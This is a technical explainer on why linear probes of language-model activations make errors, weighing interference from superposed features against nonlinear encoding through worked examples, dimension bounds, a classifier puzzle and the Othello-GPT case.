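# Why linear probes err: interference from superposed features or nonlinear encoding

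## Linear probes and the two explanations of their errors

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts one property of a text from a weighted sum of the values in a language model's internal state. Researchers train it on labeled texts and then test it on new ones. If it does well, the internal state must carry the property in some form, but poor performance is much harder to interpret. Most probes are right most of the time but make some persistent errors, which have two competing explanations. The first is that the model stores the property in a form that a weighted sum can read, but other properties stored in the same space interfere with the reading. The second is that the model stores the property in a form that no single weighted sum can capture.

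### Activations, features and probes

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a 3,584-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations may carry, such as being a question, being in French or having a positive tone. It can be either present or absent, or vary by degree. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions without firmly committing to any. They also pointed out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on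 what we take the features to be.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Because a text has many tokens, the probe's designer must choose which tokens' activations to use. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) fits a linear probe to the last token at one layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that averages the weighted sum over all tokens and gives a positive answer when the average passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe can also use products of activations, thresholds or hidden units. The usual choice is a small neural network, or MLP, which computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and takes a weighted sum of the results.

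Papers on linear probes often report accuracy, AUC or R². Accuracy is the share of right answers. It makes a probe look better than it is when one answer is rare. If 10% of texts are French, a probe that always answers "not French" is 90% accurate. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen text in another language, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. It doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. For graded features the usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A sentiment probe with an R² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance in sentiment unexplained.

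More training data does not eliminate all of a probe's errors, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for those that remain. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones with up to a million labels, and the error, measured as 1 minus AUC, fell towards a floor that depends on the size of the model. The law they fitted on smaller models predicts an error of 0.077 for a linear probe on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at a million labels.

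### Storing a feature and reading it back

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store features as directions in activation space. Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one.

*Linear representation* is a claim about storage. Each feature i has a fixed vector aᵢ, and the activations f are the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value:

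f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, or for short f = Az.

Here z lists the values of all m features on the text, and the vectors aᵢ are the columns of the matrix A. If "French" has the value 1, its vector is added to the sum at full length, whatever else the text contains.

*Linear accessibility* is a claim about reading. For feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ such that

⟨bᵢ, f⟩ ≈ zᵢ,

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of the activations with the entries of bᵢ as weights, and ≈ means that the result is within a chosen tolerance of the true value on every text under consideration.

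The first claim does not imply the second. Garg and colleagues draw a case in which both hold, with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a plane. If "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), the two overlap, but linear probes can still separate them. The probe vector (1, −0.75) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) returns 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". If a third feature, "French", is added to the same plane with the vector (0, 1), a probe for "happy" would have to return 0 for both "cat" and "French". The only vector in the plane at right angles to both is the zero vector, which also returns 0 for "happy".

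In this example, a linear probe can't get even a yes-or-no answer right for every text, let alone an exact value. Texts that are not happy land on the corners of a square, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), depending on whether they are about cats and whether they are in French. A happy text with neither of the other features lands on (0.6, 0.8), inside the square, and no straight line can separate a point inside a square from all four corners. Every linear probe for "happy" therefore misclassifies at least one of these five points, although the activations are an exact sum of feature vectors. A nonlinear probe could classify every text correctly, because the eight possible combinations of features land on eight different points.

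Real layers have thousands of dimensions instead of two, but they may also have to hold very many features. Garg and colleagues prove that when many features are active together, guaranteeing that they can be read linearly requires many more dimensions than recovering them nonlinearly.

The two claims have been confused before. Elhage and colleagues listed making features "linearly accessible" to the next layer as one benefit of linear representations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the distinction is "routinely overlooked". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose calling a feature linearly represented, for a given model, layer and dataset, if some weighted sum plus a constant predicts it with an average loss below a set tolerance. In Garg and colleagues' terms, this is a form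 of accessibility. The "happy" feature above is not linearly represented by this definition if the tolerance is strict, but it is by the definition f = Az. Part of the disagreement about failed probes therefore comes from different definitions. From here on, "linear representation" means f = Az.

### Superposition and nonlinear encoding

The crowded plane is a small example of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Overlap then does little harm, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

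When superposed features occur together, they can cause interference, which is the part of a probe's output for one feature that comes from other active features. If the weights of a French probe point slightly in the direction for "mentions Paris", the probe's output for "French" will be slightly higher on every text about Paris. Interference can also lower the output.

A linear probe can sometimes recover a feature despite superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes "linear superposition", where a linear decoder recovers the feature to a chosen R², from "non-linear superposition", where only a nonlinear decoder does. The second name can mislead, because the activations are still a sum of fixed directions and only the decoding has to be nonlinear.

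In nonlinear encoding, by contrast, the model stores the feature in some way other than adding a fixed direction in proportion to its value. The feature may, for instance, correspond to how far the activations lie from some centre, in either direction. *One axis and two features*, a walkthrough of a puzzle from the training organisation BlueDot, gives an example from a small text classifier with eight features. A linear probe reached an AUC above 0.99 on seven of them. On the eighth, "mentions a country", it scored 0.487, about chance level, while an MLP probe reached 0.987. Texts that mention a country lie near the middle of the axis that the classifier uses for food, and other texts lie towards both ends, so any weighted sum along that axis puts the country texts between two groups of other texts.

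The puzzle asks the solver to find the one feature that breaks the pattern, so it shows that such storage is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. For language models, the survey by Lee and colleagues lists a few candidates, including days of the week and months of the year, which form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

In both the "happy" example and the "country" example, a linear probe fails where a nonlinear one succeeds. Knowing which other feature directions are in the activations would help tell the two cases apart, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them. A dictionary is a list of estimated feature directions, usually longer than the number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a dictionary from unlabelled activations by training to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of only a few directions from the list. The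 learned directions can be badly wrong, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in experiments where they knew the true ones.

### The other 5%

Suppose a probe for "the text is in French" is right 95% of the time. The figure is made up but realistic. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports accuracies above 90% for probes that identify the language of a text, across six models and at every layer after the initial embedding. Out of 1,000 texts, our probe gets 50 wrong, and we want to know why.

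If interference caused the errors, every French text among the 50 has the French vector in its activations at full strength, and every English text has none of it. Other features in the text moved the probe's output to the wrong side of the threshold. An English review of a restaurant in Paris might activate features for the city, for food and for accented letters. Each of them overlaps a little with the probe's weights, and together they raise the output. A French text about software might activate features that lower it by as much. If this explanation is right, the errors should be concentrated in texts where particular other features are active, and the overlaps should predict whether the probe's output is too high or too low.

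If nonlinear encoding causes the errors, the model has no single French vector of fixed length. It might represent French one way in ordinary prose and quite differently in song lyrics or code comments. The probe has then found a direction that works for the common case, and the 50 errors occur where the real boundary between French and other languages curves away from the probe's flat one. Subtracting the contributions of Paris and the restaurant would not correct these errors.

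Some of the 50 errors may come from neither interference nor nonlinear encoding. A bilingual menu may be labeled "English", or the test texts may be much longer than the training texts, a change that Kramár and colleagues found to hurt probes for cyber-attack requests. Researchers have to rule out such causes before attributing the errors to either explanation. The errors can also have different causes. A single probe can be affected by a few bad labels, a good deal of interference and a slightly curved boundary, and the practical question is then how much each contributes.

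### Why the answer matters

Much research relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the term, 447 of them from 2025, and many of these give the hypothesis as their reason for using linear tools. A failed linear probe is not clear evidence against the hypothesis, because a probe can fail even when the hypothesis holds exactly, as in the "happy" example. But if every failure can be attributed to interference, no failed probe can count against the hypothesis, because one can always suppose another overlapping feature that nobody has labelled yet.

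It is also a mistake to treat every probe failure as evidence of nonlinear encoding. Lee and colleagues describe a model that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Linear probes on the same model reached 99% when they instead classified the stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who attributed the first result to nonlinear encoding would have rejected a linear account of the board because of a badly chosen feature.

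Wu and Wei call probes on activations a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Google has deployed probes against misuse in Gemini, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes Anthropic safeguards that combine linear probes with separate classifiers. Such monitors make mistakes that users notice. The linear probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in one independent set.

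The remedy for those false alarms depends on their cause. If features such as "mentions a weapon" interfere with the reading of "harmful", the engineer can add alarming but harmless prompts to the training data, which moves the probe's weights away from the interfering directions, or can estimate the interfering features and subtract their contribution. If the model encodes harmfulness nonlinearly, changing the weights of a linear probe won't fix the errors, and the engineer needs a different kind of probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds polynomial terms, which let a probe respond to combinations of activations. A more flexible probe may also reduce errors from interference, so its success would not show which problem caused them. If the threshold is wrong for the new data, neither change addresses the cause, and the engineer needs to recalibrate the threshold. The same study of harmful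 requests found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another.

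## How interference from other features causes probe error

If a layer stores its features as a sum of fixed vectors, the output of any linear probe is a sum of contributions from those features, so we can calculate how much of it comes from features the probe isn't meant to detect.

### Signal, cross-talk and residual

Suppose that the activations are

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + ξ.

This is the equation for linear representation with one addition. The vector ξ stands for everything in the activations that the m listed features do not account for. A probe for feature i takes the weighted sum of f with its probe vector bᵢ. Taking the weighted sum of each piece separately and adding the results gives the same number, so the output is

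⟨bᵢ, f⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩zᵢ + Σ ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩zⱼ + ⟨bᵢ, ξ⟩,

where Σ adds up the terms for every feature j other than i. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the three parts signal, cross-talk and residual. Cross-talk is another word for interference. Each active feature contributes its own value multiplied by its overlap with the probe, and inactive features contribute nothing.

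As an invented example, suppose the French vector contributes 1 to the French probe's output and the threshold is 0.5. The probe also overlaps by 0.25 with "mentions Paris", 0.15 with "food" and 0.2 with "accented letters". None of these overlaps alone would reach the threshold, but an English review of a Paris restaurant activates all three features, so the output is 0.6 and the probe classifies the review as French. If the probe also overlaps by −0.35 with "software" and −0.2 with "English loanwords", either overlap alone would leave a French text above the threshold, but a French text with both features gets 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and is classified as not French.

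Whether an error counts as cross-talk or residual depends on which features are listed. If nobody has listed "accented letters", its 0.2 is part of ⟨bᵢ, ξ⟩ and looks like noise. The residual also includes anything the model stores nonlinearly. An incomplete list makes interference look smaller than it is, which is a problem for measuring cross-talk in real models.

### Probe directions and feature directions

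The overlaps in the formula are between the probe and the other features' vectors. Overlap between two features' vectors causes no probe error if each feature's probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector, as with "cat" and "happy" in the plane.

Garg and colleagues show that a probe can work even when it is nearly at right angles to its feature's vector. Their construction (Proposition 9) starts from a large set of unit vectors nearly at right angles to each other: one vector cᵢ for each feature, and two spare ones, a* and b*. With one choice of constants, the layer stores feature i along aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*, and the probe for it is bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*. Because a* and b* are nearly at right angles to each other and to every cᵢ, they add almost nothing to the inner product ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which is close to ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩. That is 1 for the probe's own feature and almost 0 for any other, so the probes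 work. Yet any two feature vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9, and each has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe.

This requires longer vectors, and a long probe vector magnifies the residual. Garg and colleagues also prove that when all the vectors have a length near 1 and the errors are small, each probe must point nearly along its own feature, and different features must be nearly at right angles.

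Trained probes also point away from their features because training rewards any direction that helps separate the two classes, including one that cancels other things that vary in the same activations. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) works through a case with one signal and one distractor, in which the distractor largely determines the direction of the best weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroimaging to distinguish a probe's direction from its feature's. A probe is a "filter", the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is a "pattern", the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

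In language models, a probe's weights and the matching pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. A probe's weights are thus a poor guide to its feature's direction and to which other features lie close to it.

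A readout is *tied* if it uses each feature's own vector as the probe (bᵢ = aᵢ) and *untied* if its weights can take any values. Trained linear probes are untied. Simple estimates of cross-talk often assume a tied readout, so they can overstate the error of a good probe.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to solve completely. A layer with a single dimension stores two features, which we can call "French" (z₁) and "contains code" (z₂), in opposite directions:

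f = z₁ − z₂.

Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. For p = 0.1 there are four cases:

| Features present | Probability | Activation f | Best linear prediction of z₁ | ReLU prediction of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| French only | 0.09 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| code only | 0.09 | −1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| both | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The best linear prediction is p + f/2. Its R² equals the squared correlation between z₁ and f. The variance of z₁ is p(1 − p), and so is its covariance with f, because z₂ is independent of it. The variance of f is twice that. Hence

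R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2,

whatever the value of p. Making both features rarer does not help, because it reduces the signal and the cross-talk by the same proportion.

A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to f gives the right value of z₁ except when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Its squared error is therefore p², and its R² is 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.89 at p = 0.1. Because f is an exact sum of two feature vectors, the gap between 0.50 and 0.89 does not show that the encoding is nonlinear.

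A linear probe does well if we only want a yes-or-no answer. Applying a threshold to its output, with the rule "French if f is above 0.5", gives a wrong answer only when both features are present. At p = 0.1 the rule is right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for always answering "not French". The AUC is also high, at 0.955. A French text and a non-French text get the same output only if both have f = 0, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In all other pairs the French text scores higher, so counting ties as half gives 0.91 + 0.045 = 0.955. A threshold on the ReLU's output gives exactly the same answers as the linear rule, so the nonlinear decoder is no more accurate despite its large advantage in R².

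The linear probe has a low R² because R² depends on how close its output is to the correct value. On a text with code and no French, the correct value is 0, but the probe returns −0.4. Classifying with a threshold would hide this error, because all outputs below the threshold are classified the same way.

Storing features this way reduces the network's total squared error when p is below 1/2. If the network used the whole dimension for "French" and always output 0 for "code", the error would be p. With the opposed pair and a ReLU, it is 2p². At p = 0.1, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Elhage and colleagues found such opposed pairs in their trained toy networks.

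The limit of 1/2 for two features in one dimension is a special case of a general limit. Suppose that a layer with d dimensions holds m uncorrelated features of equal variance, with no residual. The overlaps ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix. Perfect reading requires this to be the identity matrix, which has rank m (the rank is the number of linearly independent rows). But because all the vectors lie in d dimensions, the matrix has a rank of at most d. Shi and colleagues show that even the best untied readout therefore has a total squared error of at least (m − d) times the variance of one feature. The total variance is m times that of one feature, so the average R² over all features can't exceed d/m.

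A tied readout has a larger error than the best untied one. When the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible, its error is m/d times as large. In the example, the tied readout returns z₁ − z₂, while the best readout returns half of that. Even with the best constant added, the tied readout's R² is 0.

### Many small overlaps

In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a probe is more likely to face many weak sources of interference than one strong one. A rough estimate treats the feature directions as random. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average overlap of 0 with a variance of 1/d. If k − 1 other features are active, each with a value of 1, the cross-talk on a tied readout is a sum of k − 1 such overlaps. Its standard deviation is

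√((k − 1)/d),

and with many active features its distribution is close to a normal curve. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use a more general version of the formula, in which the variance is the number of active features times their mean squared strength times the mean squared overlap. The mean squared overlap approaches 1/d when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

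With k = 100 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above the output expected for an absent feature, so cross-talk causes false alarms on about 0.065% of inputs that lack the feature. Misses are equally rare. In a layer with 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.44 and the false alarm rate rises to about 13%.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.065% can make many of a probe's alarms wrong if the feature is rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million inputs have the feature. The probe detects 999 of them, but it also gives about 650 false alarms on the other 999,000 inputs. Its accuracy is over 99.9%, but its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 61%. In the 512-dimensional layer, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

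Cross-talk lowers R² even more. A feature present in one input in 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, while the cross-talk at d = 4,096 has a variance of about 0.024. Even with the best rescaling of the probe's output, R² is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.024), or 0.04. The same probe has an AUC above 0.9999. We should therefore expect a very low R² and a nearly perfect AUC when a rare feature shares a layer with many others, and this combination doesn't suggest that the model has stored the feature in an unusual way.

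*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) shows theoretically that when features greatly outnumber dimensions, their unavoidable overlap prevents linear readouts from estimating feature values with very small error. A thresholded readout can still give correct yes-or-no answers if the total interference stays below the margin.

The estimate depends on several simplifications. Features that vary in strength cause more cross-talk. In the model of Guo and colleagues, strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the mean squared strength is 4/3 instead of 1. At k = 100 and d = 4,096, this raises the standard deviation to 0.18 and the false alarm rate to about 0.27%, four times the earlier figure. An untied probe can do better than the estimate if its direction overlaps less with the features that interfere most often. The biggest simplification is treating the active features as a random draw.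 Real texts have topics, so features that overlap with the probe may be active together much more often, or less often, than in a random draw.

### Reading every combination correctly

The random estimate describes typical inputs. Requiring the readout to work for every possible combination of k active features is stricter. Garg and colleagues found that the number of dimensions this takes must grow almost as fast as the square of k, even if the designer can choose both the feature vectors and the probes.

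To prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough, we give each feature a random vector with entries ±1/√d and use the same vectors as probes. If d is a sufficiently large multiple of k² log m/ε², where ε is the largest error we will accept, then with high probability no two of the m vectors overlap by more than ε/k. At most k features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, so the cross-talk on any probe is at most k · ε/k = ε.

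To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues must rule out every better design, including those in which probes point in different directions from their features. They again use the grid of overlaps ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, whose diagonal entries must all be close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that if such a grid has low rank, some off-diagonal entry must be large. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about m/4k features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair in which one feature's probe overlaps with the other feature by more than ε/k.

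The proof then represents features as points in a network, with a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem implies that if every group of that size contains a line, the network must have so many lines that at least one probe overlaps by more than ε/k with 2k different features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. On an input where exactly those k features are active and the probe's own feature is absent, their contributions add up to more than ε, so the readout fails. To avoid this, d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

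Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing from the 2000s, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every combination of k features exactly. One method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest total of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations. It succeeds if different sparse combinations of the feature vectors are well separated, which is true of random vectors with high probability. Two lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k places, so it is enough that no combination of 2k or fewer features comes close to cancelling out. The bound comes from the number of such combinations, whose logarithm grows like k log(m/k).

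Basis pursuit does better than a linear probe because it estimates all the active features together. Once it attributes part of the activations to "Paris", that part no longer counts as evidence for "French". A linear probe applies the same weights to every input, so it can't adjust for which other features are active.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. These figures leave out the unknown constants in both formulas, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two kinds of recovery. They also apply the theorem outside the range where it was proved. Garg and colleagues prove their bound on numerical error only for tolerances above √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which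 is 2.2 here and exceeds the range of a feature that is either 0 or 1.

Garg and colleagues show in their Theorem 12 that yes-or-no features are not much easier in the worst case, even though a threshold tolerates most numerical errors. The same lower bound holds when each probe has its own threshold and only has to put the output on the correct side, provided that k is below √m. In the illustration √m is 1,000, so the theorem covers it. Passing the output through a ReLU or any other function that never decreases makes no difference, because it leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. The opposed pair in the previous example fits this result, since its threshold is right on every input with at most one active feature but fails when both are active.

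These bounds are a poor guide to how often an ordinary probe is wrong, because the input that makes it fail may almost never occur. In the random-direction estimate, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 features whose overlap with a given probe is most positive would together add about 6.2 to its output, compared with a signal of 1. A random set of 100 features typically adds or subtracts about 0.16. The worst set is about 40 standard deviations from the average, so it would practically never occur by chance.

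The limits for typical inputs are therefore much less strict. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies m yes-or-no features in a layer with d dimensions, using a tied readout and a threshold for each feature. The readout can handle every combination of active features only up to a number on the order of √d. If all pairs of feature directions overlapped equally, the exact limit for a million features in 4,096 dimensions would be 32. If the active features are random, the readout identifies all of them with high probability up to a number on the order of d/log m, which grows much faster with d.

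Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, reaches a similar conclusion by fixing one set of active features in advance and drawing the directions at random. The number of dimensions then has to grow only in proportion to k log m, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features. With no noise and 100 active features out of a million, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions for all million readouts to be within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability. In a layer with only 4,096 dimensions, each single probe would rarely be wrong, but six or seven hundred of the million would give a false alarm on a typical input. Detecting one feature with one probe is therefore far easier than listing every active feature.

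### When no probe can recover the feature

A better decoder can correct some errors from interference, but not all. In the one-dimensional example, a text with both French and code has the same activation as a text with neither, so even the best possible decoder cannot distinguish the two. At p = 0.1, that decoder's R² is 0.890, barely above the ReLU's 0.889.

In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a layer stores red, green and blue as three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue lands on the same point, because equal amounts of the three vectors cancel out. The point alone therefore doesn't determine how much green the colour contains. If the layer only has to store colours made from at most two of the three, the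 salmon pink never occurs, and each point stands for a single colour.

A feature can't be recovered from an input's activations if another permitted combination of features gives the same activations but a different value for that feature. These collisions always exist when a layer has more features than dimensions and the features can take any value, but they matter only if the colliding combinations occur. If no combination of 2k or fewer features cancels out, different combinations of at most k active features always give different activations, so some decoder can tell them apart. Restricting features to 0 and 1 removes more collisions, which is why the plane with "cat", "happy" and "French" has none.

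Two combinations that nearly collide can be as hard to tell apart as two that collide exactly. If the distance between them is smaller than the typical size of the residual ξ, the residual hides the difference in practice, even though a noiseless calculation could recover it.

A feature may also be missing from the layer. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with 50 active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of almost zero length. For the features in that group, the signal term ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩zᵢ is close to zero, so no probe can read them. The width needed to give every feature a usable vector grew in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor, much like the bound for nonlinear recovery.

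If both a linear and a nonlinear probe fail, the layer may have lost the feature, or the nonlinear probe may be too weak to perform the sparse recovery that basis pursuit does.

### When interference helps

Cross-talk can also be useful if the features that cause it tend to appear together with the one we want to detect.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. The networks compressed each list into a few hundred dimensions or more and then rebuilt it, using each word's own vector to read that word back. The researchers therefore knew every feature and its direction exactly.

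Words that often appear together ended up with vectors pointing in similar directions. The vector for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so a passage containing both words gave a higher output for "Christmas" than "Christmas" alone would have. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, because each month appears most often with its neighbours in the calendar. No month's vector was at right angles to all the others, yet a purely linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

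With a tied readout, the signal for feature i is its value multiplied by ‖aᵢ‖², the squared length of its vector. If the total output is exactly right, cross-talk must supply the remaining (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ. For a feature with ‖aᵢ‖² = 0.3, 70% of a correct output comes from other features. A linear readout can be right in this way for all features at once if they are so strongly correlated that their values vary in at most d independent directions. The limit of d/m on the average R² doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes uncorrelated features.

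Word counts in real text only approximately meet this condition, so some harmful interference remains. The reconstruction of the word "Beatles" had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages but near zero when the word appeared alone. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. The same words also raised the output for "Beatles" in passages that didn't contain it, where the network used a ReLU and a negative bias to suppress the false positive.

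Common words were easier to recover with a linear decoder than rare ones. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and the networks are much simpler than a language model, but the result shows that one layer can contain both features that a linear decoder can recover and features that require a nonlinear one.

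A probe trained on ordinary text will use this kind of help if it lowers the training error. Its score then partly measures how well the context predicts the feature, so the probe becomes less reliable when the context changes. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July". If a probe for "Christmas" relies on "December", its score won't get that boost in a text about a summer Christmas party, and it may falsely detect Christmas in a text about December tax deadlines.

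## How nonlinear encoding causes probe error

In the examples so far, each feature adds a fixed vector to the activations, and a probe makes mistakes because other features add their vectors too. A model could also encode a feature in a way that no fixed vector describes. A linear probe for that feature can then make mistakes even if no other feature overlaps with the feature.

### The fixed-vector criterion

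Take a yes-or-no feature z, such as "French", and let c stand for everything else about the text. The activations are some function f(z, c), and we can always write it as

f(z, c) = f(0, c) + z · v(c), where v(c) = f(1, c) − f(0, c).

The vector v(c) is the change in the activations when the feature goes from absent to present and the rest of the text stays the same. If v(c) is the same in every context, the feature has a linear representation by definition, however complicated f(0, c) is. A yes-or-no feature is therefore encoded nonlinearly when v(c) depends on the context. The feature can't follow a curve, because it has only two values and none in between.

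The output of a probe b is ⟨b, f(0, c)⟩ + z⟨b, v(c)⟩. Interference affects the first term, so it shifts the output by the same amount whether or not the text is French. Nonlinear encoding affects the second term, so the strength of the signal varies. Suppose "French" raises the output by 1 in ordinary prose but by only 0.3 in song lyrics, and the threshold is 0.5. The probe misses French lyrics even if nothing else contributes to its output, and it makes no mistakes on English lyrics. If interference from "song lyrics" caused these misses, it would lower the outputs for English lyrics too.

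A varying v(c) doesn't always cause errors. If "French" adds (1, 0) in prose and (0, 1) in lyrics, the probe vector (1, 1) returns 1 in both cases. But if it adds (1, 0) in prose and (−1, 0) in lyrics, the average activation over one prose text and one song is the same whether both are French or neither is. Any linear probe's average output is then also the same, so no threshold can separate the two French texts from the two others. The same failure occurs whenever some weighted average of the added vectors is zero. If no such average exists, there is a direction along which the feature raises the output in every context, but a single threshold works only if f(0, c) is steady enough along that direction. Garg and colleagues leave open the general question of when linear probes can read features that a model stores nonlinearly.

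A graded feature can trace a curve in activation space as its value z changes. In the simplest case, the feature adds a vector γ(z) that depends on z but not on the context. Linear representation requires γ(z) = za for a fixed vector a, so that equal changes in z produce equal steps along a straight line. If γ(z) bends, a linear probe works well only if the curve advances steadily along some direction, and it works badly if the curve doubles back along every direction.

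### Two features on one axis

In the text classifier from the BlueDot puzzle, the vector for "mentions a country" appears to reverse direction depending on whether the text is about food. The classifier is a small network built as an exercise, not a language model. An off-the-shelf encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, and five more layers turn these into probabilities for eight features. The puzzle is about one 64-dimensional hidden layer, where an MLP can detect "country" but a linear probe does no better than chance.

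The published walkthrough tests several simple explanations. "Country" is not a combination of two of the other labels, since the best of 63 combinations using AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true) matches it on 51.2% of texts. The country texts don't form one cluster either, since assigning each text to the class with the nearer average is right only 49.5% of the time. Country texts do have shorter activation vectors, and vector length alone gives an AUC of 0.79.

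A quadratic probe, which can use squares and products, reaches an AUC of 0.973 on the eight directions in which the activations vary most. It relies mostly on one axis, which has a cosine of 0.87 with the weights of the linear probe for "food". On its own, the squared projection onto the food axis predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of the projection indicates whether the text is about food, and its magnitude indicates whether it mentions a country.

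We can imitate this geometry with four made-up positions on the axis:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No food | −3 | −1 |
| Food | 3 | 1 |

Mentioning a country adds 2 to a text without food and −2 to a text with food. In the walkthrough's data, each of the four combinations has between 365 and 386 texts, so the two shifts almost cancel on average. Every country text scores above the non-country texts at −3 and below those at 3, which makes the AUC exactly 0.5. Squaring the position separates the classes perfectly, with country texts at 1 and the rest at 9. Accuracy would make the probe's failure look less severe than AUC does, because the rule "country if above −2" is right for three of the four groups.

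The reported geometry implies that a linear probe should be able to read "country" within food texts and within non-food texts, but with opposite signs. The walkthrough did not measure this. The same geometry suggests a quick way to check other failed probes by splitting the data by a second feature and training a linear probe on each half, but it is hard to know which feature to split by.

### Stored features and computed labels

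A linear probe can also fail because its label is a combination of features that the model stores linearly. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, the Othello model from the first section. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million random legal games without giving it the rules. It learned to make legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, little better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. MLP probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the random network. The researchers concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board.

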